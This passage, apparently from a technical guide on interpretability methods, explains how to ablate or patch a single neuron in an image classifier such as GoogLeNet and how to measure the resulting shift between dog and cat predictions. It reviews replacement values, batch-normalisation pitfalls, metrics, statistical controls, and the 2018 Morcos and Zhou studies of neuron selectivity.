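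These results are consistent with the damage depending on how far the replacement lies from the neuron's usual values. A histogram of the neuron's activations on the dog and cat photographs therefore helps in choosing a replacement. If most activations are zero, zero is a reasonable choice. If they cluster around a value well above zero, zeroing the neuron mostly tests the effect of removing a constant, so the mean or a resampled value is better.

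Mean ablation can also hide a neuron's effect when logit changes are averaged across images. If a logit rises by a fixed amount $g$ per unit of activation, mean ablation changes it by $g(\bar a - a)$, which averages to zero over the images used to calculate $\bar a$. If the neuron detects floppy ears, for example, the Labrador logit would fall on photographs of Labradors and rise on photographs of cats, and these changes would cancel. To see the effect, the researcher has to average the changes for dog and cat photographs separately.

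### The constant that does the least harm

Li and Janson argue that a replacement can hurt a network by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Zeroing a floppy-ear neuron on a Labrador could do both. The later layers lose the evidence of floppy ears, and they receive the signal they would get from that neuron for a husky, whose ears stand up. They might also receive a combination of features that never occurred in training, such as a Labrador's head with no trace of its ears.

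An experiment on importance is usually after the first effect only. To reduce the second, optimal ablation searches for the constant that changes the network's predictions least:

$$a^*_k = \arg\min_{a}\ g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim D}\Big[L\big(p(I;\ a_k \to a),\ p(I)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of images, $p(I)$ is the original list of class probabilities and $L$ measures how far the altered probabilities are from it. No replacement that ignores the image can do better on average. If the replacement is a random value $A$ chosen independently of $I$, its expected loss is an average of $g$ over different constants, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

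$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ \ge\ g(a^*_k)$$

The inequality applies to zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling, but not to patching from an image chosen to resemble $I$, because that replacement can still carry information about $I$.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They conclude that most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing. However, their components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and a single image channel can carry less false information than these.

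*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a procedure for finding the constant. It starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, with 20 examples per step. It checks the loss on separate examples every 50 steps and stops if the loss hasn't improved for 150 steps. This is more complex than necessary for one constant in one channel. The researcher can try a few dozen values between zero and the neuron's maximum and plot the loss, which also shows how much worse zero and the mean are than the best value.

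The images in $D$ should include equal numbers of dogs and cats. Dogs far outnumber cats in ImageNet's validation set, so a constant tuned on the whole set would mainly suit dogs. It could end up near the neuron's typical activation for a floppy-eared dog. The ablation would then barely affect those dogs, but it would make the neuron falsely signal a floppy ear in every cat image. The photographs used to choose the neuron and tune the constant should be separate from those used in the final test.

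### Choosing an image to copy from

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching tests only what differs between the two inputs. In one of their examples, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian translation of the original sentence finds the parts that deal with language.

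The same applies to photographs. Copying a neuron's activation from another floppy-eared dog into the Labrador run would change little, even if the neuron were essential for recognising Labradors. Resampling has the same limitation. Yavuz's 12 neurons carried nothing that distinguished one capital question from another, but their activations might have differed on questions about something else. A test of the choice between dogs and cats should therefore replace activations from dog photographs with activations from cat photographs, and vice versa. A tabby differs from a Labrador in fur and snout as well as ears, so isolating the effect of the ears requires two images that differ only in the ears.

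The result also depends on the direction of copying. The later neuron in the earlier ear-and-snout example computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{ear} + \text{snout} - 1)$. If both inputs are 1 on a dog and 0 on a cat, copying the cat's ear value into the dog's run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the ear signal is necessary. Copying the dog's ear value into the cat's run leaves the output at 0 because the snout signal is still missing, so the ear signal is not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

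Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the way an input is altered can change the findings. They altered the key words of a sentence either by adding random noise to the numbers that represent them or by swapping them for similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored activations from the original sentence one group at a time to see which mattered. In GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. In GPT-2-small, noise made one attention head appear to harm the answer, although earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect, with some tentative evidence, that noise puts the model into states unlike those it was trained on. They recommend swapping in similar, realistic inputs.

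For an image classifier, the replacement activations should come from other photographs, not from noise. The vision transformer results support this. When Pochinkov and colleagues filled in activations from random pixels, accuracy fell to 39.29%, about nine points lower than when they used constants.

No replacement is neutral in every case, so using at least two is sensible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. Zero ablation and resampling between dogs and cats would be a good pair for the floppy-ear neuron. If zeroing has a large effect and resampling has almost none, the neuron probably supplies a constant.

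### Editing one channel in code

In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, a researcher can attach a function called a forward hook to a layer. PyTorch runs the function each time the layer finishes, and uses whatever it returns as the layer's output. In outline:

```python
def edit_channel(k, replace, where=None):
    def hook(layer, inputs, output):   # output[image, channel, row, column]
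        old = output[:, k]
        new = replace(old)
        if where is not None:          # True at the positions to edit
            new = torch.where(where, new, old)
        edited = output.clone()
        edited[:, k] = new
        return edited
    return hook

clean = model(photos)
handle = model.mixed4d.register_forward_hook(
    edit_channel(k, lambda a: 0 * a))
silenced = model(photos)
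handle.remove()
effect = silenced - clean              # one row of logits per photo
```

Changing the function passed as `replace` gives the other interventions. Returning `2 * a` doubles the activation, and returning `a + c` adds a constant. It is easy to forget to remove the hook, and a leftover hook silently alters every later run. Multiplying by 1 is a useful test because it should reproduce the clean logits.

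Low numerical precision can also hide the effect of a single neuron. Yavuz first ran the capital questions in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and had to repeat them in 32 bits because the rounding was too coarse. Yavuz also included an unmodified copy of the input in every batch and measured effects against it.

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment needs to know the layer, the channel number, the replacement, the images used to calculate it, and whether the edit came before or after the ReLU. Zero ablation gives the same result either way, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$, and so does multiplying by a positive number. Replacing the activation with its mean can give different results. If the values before the ReLU on four images are −3, −3, −3 and 5, their mean is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The values after the ReLU are 0, 0, 0 and 5, with a mean of 1.25. Adding a constant can also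 give different results. Adding 2 to −3 before the ReLU still gives 0, while adding it afterwards gives 2.

The edit can cover all positions or only those over the ears. Restricting it to the ears tests the signal from the ears and leaves responses to other things, such as a fold in a blanket, unchanged. The researcher marks the ears in the photograph and converts the marked area to the 14 × 14 grid, where each position corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Each position responds to a much larger area than its own square, so some of the ear signal may lie just outside the marked region. Reporting how wide a margin the edit included is therefore useful.

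A report should also state whether the average effect covers every photograph or only those on which the neuron fires. If a neuron fires on one dog photograph in ten and zeroing it lowers the Labrador logit by 1 on each of those, the average drop over all dog photographs is only 0.1.

### Zeroing the weights instead of the output

Some researchers silence a neuron by setting its incoming weights and its constant to zero, which seems equivalent to setting its output to zero. The two differ in networks with batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks apply between the convolution and the ReLU. For each channel, it subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. After training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed numbers calculated from a large sample of the data, as *PruneNet* (2020) explains.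 If the convolution's output $u$ is zero, the normalised output is therefore

$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\,\Big|_{u=0} = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}$$

This is a constant, but it need not be zero. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = -2$. On an average image the convolution outputs −2, and the normalised value is 0.5. Setting the weights to zero makes the normalised value 2.5 at every position of every image, so a researcher who meant to silence the neuron has instead fixed it two standard deviations above its average. If $\mu$ were 2, the normalised value would be −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the mistake would do no harm and might go unnoticed.

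In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe ablating each unit by setting its weight and bias to zero. This works in the standard AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation. They also tested ResNet18, which has it, and a version of AlexNet with it added, but they do not say how they handled the normalisation step. If they left it in place, some of the units they counted as removed may have been sending a constant signal.

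Engineers also face this problem when they prune networks, deleting channels to make them smaller and faster. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) points out that batch normalisation can turn a zero input into a nonzero output unless its bias $\beta$ is also zero. Setting only the scale $\gamma$ to zero still leaves a constant output of $\beta$. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) adds the effect of this constant to the next layer's bias before deleting the channel.

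The problem can arise in one saved copy of a network but not in another. After training, engineers often merge batch normalisation into the convolution before it to speed up the network, as *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. Setting the merged layer's weights and bias to zero does give an output of zero. GoogLeNet's original design has no batch normalisation, but the version in PyTorch's torchvision library does, so the same weight edit can silence a neuron in one copy and boost it in another. The hook avoids the problem if it edits the output after both the normalisation and the ReLU.

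## Measuring the shift between dog and cat classes

Running a photograph through the network with and without the edit gives two lists of 1,000 logits. The researcher then needs a measure that turns them into one number for the shift between dogs and cats. Common measures can differ widely on the same run, so it is best to choose one before seeing the results.

### A worked example with three classes

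Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and its logits on one photograph are 8.0 for Labrador, 6.0 for beagle and 6.5 for tiger cat. A floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4 and feeds directly into these logits with weights of +0.5, +0.6 and −0.2. It contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the Labrador logit, 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to beagle and 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8 to tiger cat. Zeroing the neuron removes these contributions, and doubling its activation adds them again.

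For the original logits, the softmax terms are $e^{8.0} \approx 2981$, $e^{6.0} \approx 403$ and $e^{6.5} \approx 665$, which add up to about 4,050. The Labrador probability is therefore 2981/4050 = 0.74. The dog-cat log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of total dog probability to total cat probability, here $\ln\big((2981+403)/665\big) = 1.63$.

| | Original | Neuron zeroed | Neuron doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
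| Labrador logit | 8.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Beagle logit | 6.0 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Tiger cat logit | 6.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Labrador probability | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Beagle probability | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Tiger cat probability | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Labrador minus tiger cat (logits) | 1.5 | −1.3 | 4.3 |
| Labrador minus beagle (logits) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Dog-cat log-odds | 1.63 | −1.21 | 4.48 |
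| Top prediction | Labrador | Tiger cat | Labrador |

Zeroing the neuron lowers both dog classes relative to the cat class, and the log-odds of dog over cat fall by 2.84. It also widens Labrador's lead over beagle from 2.0 to 2.4, because the neuron supports beagle slightly more than Labrador. A researcher who compared only the two breeds would conclude that the neuron counts against "Labrador retriever", even though it supports that class over the cat.

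### What probabilities hide

The Labrador logit moves by 2.0 in both interventions, yet the Labrador probability falls by 0.53 after zeroing and rises by only 0.09 after doubling. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how fast the probability of class $c$ changes with each logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i} = -\,p_c\,p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

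The product $p_c(1-p_c)$ is largest at a probability of 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Adding 2 to a class's logit raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but from 0.99 only to 0.999, and from 0.001 only to 0.007. A neuron with a large effect on the logits can therefore look unimportant on photographs where the classifier is already confident.

Measuring effects by probability has caused researchers to miss components in a language model. GPT-2 small has two attention heads (units that move information between words) that work against the right answer in sentences about Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda restored heads one at a time in altered sentences, where the right answer had an average probability of 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass the threshold of two standard deviations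 from the mean. When they replaced all the names in the sentence, the probability started at 0.0005 and revealed neither head, but the difference between two logits still revealed them. On a photograph of a Labrador, the probability of "tiger cat" may be just as low, so it couldn't fall far enough to show that a neuron suppresses it.

A class's probability can change while its own logit stays the same, as the formula for $i \neq c$ shows. If an edit raised only the tiger cat logit, from 6.5 to 8.5, the Labrador logit would stay at 8.0, but the Labrador probability would fall from 0.74 to 0.36.

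Combining the two formulas gives the effect of a small change in a neuron's activation $a$. If $w_k$ is the rate at which the logit of class $k$ rises with $a$, then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a} = p_c\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(w_c - w_k)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps of the image regions that support a class. A change in probability is therefore a mixture of logit differences, each weighted by the probability of the competing class. If the strongest competitor to "Labrador retriever" on a photograph is "golden retriever", the Labrador probability mostly reflects the choice between those two breeds and contains little information about cats.

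### Logits, logit gaps and log-odds

A single logit does not saturate, but it has no fixed zero point, since adding the same amount to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters an image classifier by adding the same term to every logit, where the term depends on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The change strongly distorts heatmaps based on a logit but does not affect the probabilities or heatmaps based on them. A single logit could be misleading in the same way for a neuron that detects animals in general. Zeroing that neuron might lower the Labrador logit by 2, but also lower every other animal logit by 2.

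Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities for gradient-based attribution, except in methods where saturation makes the gradients vanish. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the gap between two logits, as do Zhang and Nanda. For a dog-cat experiment, the gap is better because a term common to all logits cancels out and the gap does not flatten when the classifier is confident. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of a language model, argues that the gap measures an edit's success better than the share of flipped predictions does.

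The gap depends on which class the researcher compares against. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses the correct-class margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among all the others. This suits the paper's purpose of predicting whether an answer is right, but in the three-class example it would hide most of the effect of doubling. Before doubling, the highest other logit is the tiger cat's, and the margin is 8.0 − 6.5 = 1.5. After doubling, it is the beagle's, and the margin is 10.0 − 8.4 = 1.6. The margin rises by 0.1, although Labrador's lead over the cat grows by 2.8.

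The dog-cat log-odds avoids picking a single rival by including every dog class and every domestic cat class. Let $D$ be ImageNet's 118 dog classes and $C$ its five domestic cat classes. Then

$$L = \ln\frac{\sum_{d\in D}p_d}{\sum_{c\in C}p_c} = \ln\sum_{d\in D}e^{z_d} \;-\; \ln\sum_{c\in C}e^{z_c}$$

The effect of an edit is the change in $L$. A fall of 2.84, as in the example, divides the odds of dog against cat by about 17. If an edit only moves probability from one breed to another, $L$ does not change. In PyTorch, with the classes in ImageNet's usual order, it takes one line:

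```python
L = logits[:, 151:269].logsumexp(1) - logits[:, 281:286].logsumexp(1)
```

Within each group, the most probable classes dominate the sum. If zeroing a neuron lowers the Chihuahua logit by 3 on a photograph of a Labrador, $L$ will hardly move, because "Chihuahua" had almost no probability to begin with. Subtracting the average cat logit from the average dog logit would reflect that change, but it would also give each of 117 very improbable breeds as much weight as the Labrador.

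The two groups differ in size, so $L$ is $\ln(118/5) = 3.16$, not zero, when all logits are equal. An edit that only damages the network and pushes its output towards equal logits would raise $L$ on a cat photograph that started at −4 and lower it on a dog photograph that started at 9. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any logit gap can produce this kind of false positive, and advise looking at the individual logits too. Comparing dog and cat photographs also helps, because zeroing a neuron that favours dogs should lower $L$ on both wherever the neuron fires, while general damage moves $L$ in opposite directions.

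The log-odds also exclude the other 877 classes. If an edit raises the probability of "sports car" and thereby halves both the dog and cat probabilities, $L$ stays the same. The researcher should therefore report the combined dog and cat probability next to $L$, and decide beforehand whether to count wolves as dogs and lynxes as cats.

### Changed predictions and accuracy

The simplest measure is whether the top prediction changes. In the example it changes after zeroing but not after doubling. If the Labrador logit had started at 10.0 instead of 8.0, zeroing would still have lowered the log-odds by 2.8, but the top prediction would not have changed because Labrador would still lead by 8.0 to 7.3. A tiny shift can also flip the prediction for a photograph on which dog and cat were nearly tied. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that counting flips can attribute the whole effect to whichever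 of many contributors happens to push the answer over the threshold.

The class accuracy drop is the fall in the share of one class's photographs that the network classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from the overall accuracy drop, which is the average of the class drops when every class has the same number of photographs. With 50 validation photographs per class, each photograph accounts for two percentage points of the class's accuracy. A Labrador misclassified as a golden retriever lowers accuracy as much as one misclassified as a tabby, so a dog-cat study needs a separate count of dogs mistaken for cats and cats mistaken for dogs.

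Zhou and colleagues also summarise a neuron by the largest drop in accuracy that ablating it causes in any class, and chance can inflate that figure. Suppose a classifier correctly labels about 40 of the 50 photographs in each class, and an ablation makes it mislabel 1% of those photographs, chosen at random across all classes. By chance, about eight of the 1,000 classes would have three or more newly mislabelled photographs, a drop in accuracy of at least 6 percentage points.

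Accuracy is also uninformative when it is already close to 0% or 100%. In an October 2026 audit, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang tested the language model GPT-2 small on two tasks. The model was 99.5% accurate at a copying task, in which it read four words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth. It was 0.0% accurate at adding two numbers from 1 to 20. No ablation could lower the addition score, and an ablation could make the model much less confident at copying without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for addition before ablation, could still change on both tasks.

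People who use the classifier still care most about accuracy. It makes sense to use the change in log-odds as the main result and report changed predictions beside it.

### How accurate the gradient estimate is

In the three-class example, activation times gradient is exact for the logits because the slope of each logit is a fixed weight. The estimates of 2.0, 2.4 and −0.8 match the contributions that zeroing removes.

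For other measures of the same run, the method is only approximate. The slope of the log-odds weights each dog by its share of the dog probability, 0.88 for Labrador and 0.12 for beagle:

$$4 \times \big(0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.6 + 0.2\big) \approx 2.85$$

The measured changes are 2.84 for zeroing and 2.86 for doubling, so the error is negligible. However, the estimated change in the Labrador probability is 0.31 in both directions, while the measured probability falls by 0.53 in one and rises by 0.09 in the other. Estimates should therefore use logits, logit gaps or log-odds.

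Adding a ReLU makes the estimate differ from the actual change even for the logits. Suppose the neuron reaches the Labrador logit only through a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3)$ and feeds the logit with a weight of 0.5. At $a = 4$ the later neuron outputs 1, and the slope is still 0.5, so the estimate is still 2.0. But the later neuron outputs 0 once $a$ drops to 3, so zeroing $a$ lowers the Labrador logit by only 0.5, to 7.5. If the other two logits change as before, Labrador stays ahead of the tiger cat by 7.5 to 7.3, although the estimate predicts that the answer will change. The log-odds fall to 0.22 instead of −1.21.

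The estimate can also miss a real effect. Suppose a floppy-ear neuron with activation $a$ inhibits a cat-face neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-a)$ and feeds into the tiger cat logit with a weight of 0.5. At $a = 4$, the cat-face neuron outputs 0, and a small change in $a$ doesn't alter that, so the estimate is zero and an attribution ranking would put the floppy-ear neuron at the bottom. But zeroing the floppy-ear neuron raises the cat-face neuron's output to 3, which raises the tiger cat logit by 1.5.

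*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet's pooling steps make the gradients noisy. For its heatmaps of image positions, the article spreads each pooling step's gradient over all the inputs in proportion to their activations, instead of assigning it all to the largest input. The result looks smoother but is no longer the true rate of change.

Researchers can check the estimates directly by zeroing each of mixed4d's 528 channels on a few photographs and plotting the measured shifts against the estimated ones. To check a single neuron, they can multiply its activation by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in turn. If the log-odds change linearly, the estimate is reliable on that photograph, and any bend in the line shows where the estimate starts to fail.

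Even effects measured one at a time do not simply add up. Shah and colleagues zeroed random sets of filters, 5% of the 22,720 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and recorded the correct-class margin. When they predicted these margins by adding up the effects of zeroing each filter alone, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the results. Gradient-based estimates did no better. Their method, which fits a score for every filter to the results of 100,000 random ablations per photograph, reached 0.65. Each test removed more than 1,000 filters at once, so the low correlation is not evidence against estimates for single neurons. The result is still a reason to zero all the floppy-ear neurons together, instead of adding up their separate effects, if the claim concerns all of them.

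### New photographs and the spread over them

The researcher should report both the average shift on the photographs set aside for the test and how much the shift varies between them. A histogram shows whether an average of −0.3 comes from similar shifts on every photograph or from large shifts in both directions that nearly cancel.

The spread also determines how precisely the researcher knows the average. Huang calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the test examples, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages from 2,000 such samples. For images, each draw selects a photograph. If the researcher resamples a neuron's activation from 20 other photographs for each test photograph, the 20 results are drawn together because they are not independent observations.

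To test whether a neuron matters more for one set of images than another, Shah and colleagues compare the average effects on a target set $T$ and a reference set $R$, scaled by the spread within each:

$$\tau = \frac{\mu_T - \mu_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2/n_T + \sigma_R^2/n_R}}$$

Suppose zeroing a neuron shifts the log-odds by −0.30 on average over 125 photographs of floppy-eared dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and by −0.02 over 125 photographs of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $\tau = -0.28/0.057 \approx -4.9$, far beyond what chance would usually produce. With only ten photographs of each, the same averages and standard deviations would give $\tau = -1.4$, which is weak evidence of a difference between the two groups.

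### Comparison with other neurons

Zeroing almost any active channel moves the logits a little, so a nonzero shift is weak evidence that a particular neuron matters to the decision. A matched control applies the same edit to other neurons in the same layer with similar activity. For a floppy-ear neuron in mixed4d, the controls are other mixed4d channels that fire about as often and as strongly on the test photographs. A channel that never fires on those photographs is useless as a control, because zeroing it changes nothing.

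Huang's audit of GPT-2 small used randomly drawn attention heads as controls. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads on 100 copying examples and picked the five with the largest effects on the log-probability. On 100 other examples, zeroing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads but excluding those heads. The average drop was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, and none of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

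These draws cost no extra computing, because Huang had already measured every head separately and only had to average different sets of five. The share of control sets that match or beat the chosen one gives a p-value, the probability of so large an effect if the chosen set were nothing special. With $k$ such sets out of $B$, it is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Here $k = 0$ and $B = 1000$, so $p$ is about 0.001.

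*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses a weaker control, the average over ten random sets of the same size, drawn from the whole model without excluding the components under test. With only ten sets, the p-value could not be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. Because the sets come from the whole model, they also cannot show whether random components from the same layers as those tested would have had as large an effect.

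Huang's heads did less well on the test of whether they mattered specifically for copying. Zeroing them also hurt arithmetic. The two effects differed by 0.139, and random sets of heads matched or exceeded that difference often enough to give $p = 0.078$. In the one larger run Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$). The selected heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did pass this test. The audit used a single split of the examples and only zero ablation, so part of the damage may come from zero being an abnormal value.

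Tests on an image classifier need the same kind of contrast. If zeroing the floppy-ear neuron shifts the log-odds between dogs and cats and the log-odds between trucks and buses by 0.3 each, the neuron affects the network generally. Comparing the floppy-ear neuron with snout and fur neurons in mixed4d is a stricter test, because it shows whether the neuron matters more than others that respond to dogs.

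The audit also found that an existing ablation program wrongly zeroed part of the attention block's output, where the model had already mixed the heads. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and its top five heads included none of the correct top five. A hook on mixed4d's output avoids this problem because the next layer has not yet mixed the channels, but a check that the other 527 channels are unchanged takes only one line of code.

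### Allowing for the search

If a researcher tests all 528 channels and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding, about 26 channels will pass even if none has any effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 demonstration of this error, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the error in a language model with random weights. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations appeared to correlate with whether the review was positive.

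*Go Figure* (2025) names the two usual remedies. One controls the chance of even a single false finding. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/528, or about 0.0001. The other limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts all of them up to the last one that satisfies

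$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share, such as 0.05. This suits a survey that aims to list every neuron in a layer that affects the dog-cat choice. With either method, noise can still occasionally pass, as *Go Figure* notes.

Using separate photographs to select and test neurons removes most of the need to correct for multiple tests when the claim concerns one neuron. If the researcher searches 528 channels on one set of photographs and tests only the winner on another, only one test counts. If 20 channels go forward, the correction is for 20 tests. But this works only if the measure and the replacement value are also fixed in advance. Trying zero, the mean and resampling with four measures each makes 12 tests of the same neuron, and reporting only the best result makes a correction necessary again.

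Correction does not remove effects that are real but trivial. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.6, its average over all 5,900 dog photographs in the validation set has a standard error of about 0.008. An average shift of 0.03 would then be nearly four standard errors from zero, although it changes the odds of dog against cat by only 3%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, because some effects that are large compared with chance are no larger than those in a random network. For a floppy-ear neuron, the researcher could silence a channel in a randomised GoogLeNet, where no channel has learned to detect anything, and measure how far the log-odds move.

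## What removing units has shown in trained classifiers

The studies below date from 2018 to 2026. In most, researchers removed neurons from trained image classifiers and measured the damage. None describes removing a floppy-ear or dog-head neuron and comparing the dog and cat scores. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers of scenes such as bedrooms and ski resorts. Much of that evidence came out of a 2018 dispute over whether neurons with an obvious meaning matter more than the rest.

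### "Cat neurons" and overall performance

In March 2018, Morcos and Barrett of DeepMind wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons", which fire only on pictures of cats, were no more important than neurons that respond to a confusing mixture of things. They were summarising, for a general audience, the paper by Morcos and colleagues that also compared zero with mean ablation.

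The paper itself did not single out cats. It gave each neuron a score for class selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. For a convolutional channel, the group first averaged the activation over all positions.

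They then zeroed each neuron in turn and recorded how much the loss on test images changed. If selective neurons mattered more, removing them should have raised the loss more. In the network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

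The group repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for neurons that carry information about several classes, and got similar results. They measured selectivity only for classes, not for features, and wrote that it was unclear whether their results would extend to feature selectivity.

This matters for a floppy-ear neuron because many classes share that feature. Suppose such a neuron has an average activation of 2 on each of 40 floppy-eared breeds and 0.5 on each of ImageNet's other 960 classes. Its selectivity is 0.56. A neuron that averages 2 on Labradors alone and 0.5 on every other class has a selectivity of 0.60. The index hardly distinguishes a neuron for one breed from a neuron for a part that 40 breeds share, and it doesn't measure whether either neuron separates dogs from cats.

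Most of the paper was about why some networks do well on new images and others don't. As the group removed neurons, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The damage from removing a neuron therefore depends partly on the network it belongs to, so a result from one trained copy of GoogLeNet may not hold for another.

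### How much a single class can lose

Later in 2018, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but showed that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Their best-known example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older and simpler network than GoogLeNet. They had trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The photographs that activated this unit most strongly showed beds.

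Removing the bed unit lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". With 200 validation photographs per class, the network correctly classified about 46 fewer youth hostel photographs and 30 fewer bedroom photographs.

Two classes can lose 23 and 15 points while overall accuracy falls by only about 0.2 points because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. The two drops lower that average by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. The other 363 classes account for the remaining half of the fall, though some of them gain slightly. Similarly, if removing a floppy-ear neuron lowered accuracy on 20 dog breeds by ten points each, accuracy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would fall by only 0.2 points.

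Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit for trade signs on a white background mainly lowered accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points but lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

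Chance inflates the largest drop among 365 classes, but not by nearly this much. If an ablation randomly changed the network's answers from right to wrong on 2% of all photographs and from wrong to right on as many others, the worst-hit class would typically lose about four points.

Zhou and colleagues also compared removing single units with removing random directions. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activations into random weighted combinations, zeroed one combination and rotated the result back. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on particular classes more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was far smaller. The network's own units therefore carry unusually concentrated information about certain classes.

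The dispute over selectivity also depends on whether one measures accuracy overall or on a single class. In the scene network, removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it reduced accuracy more on the class each unit affected most. This is probably because an unselective unit contributes a little to many classes, so removing it slightly reduces accuracy on all of them.

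Knowing a unit's preferences gives only a rough idea of what its removal will do. The group trained a simple model on units from three copies of the scene network to predict which class a unit's removal would harm most, then tested it on units from two other copies. It was right for 39% of the units, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading, while Zhou and colleagues concluded that interpreting them was worthwhile. The measurements support an intermediate view, that selectivity helps identify neurons that matter a great deal to a particular class but is a poor guide to how much a neuron matters overall.

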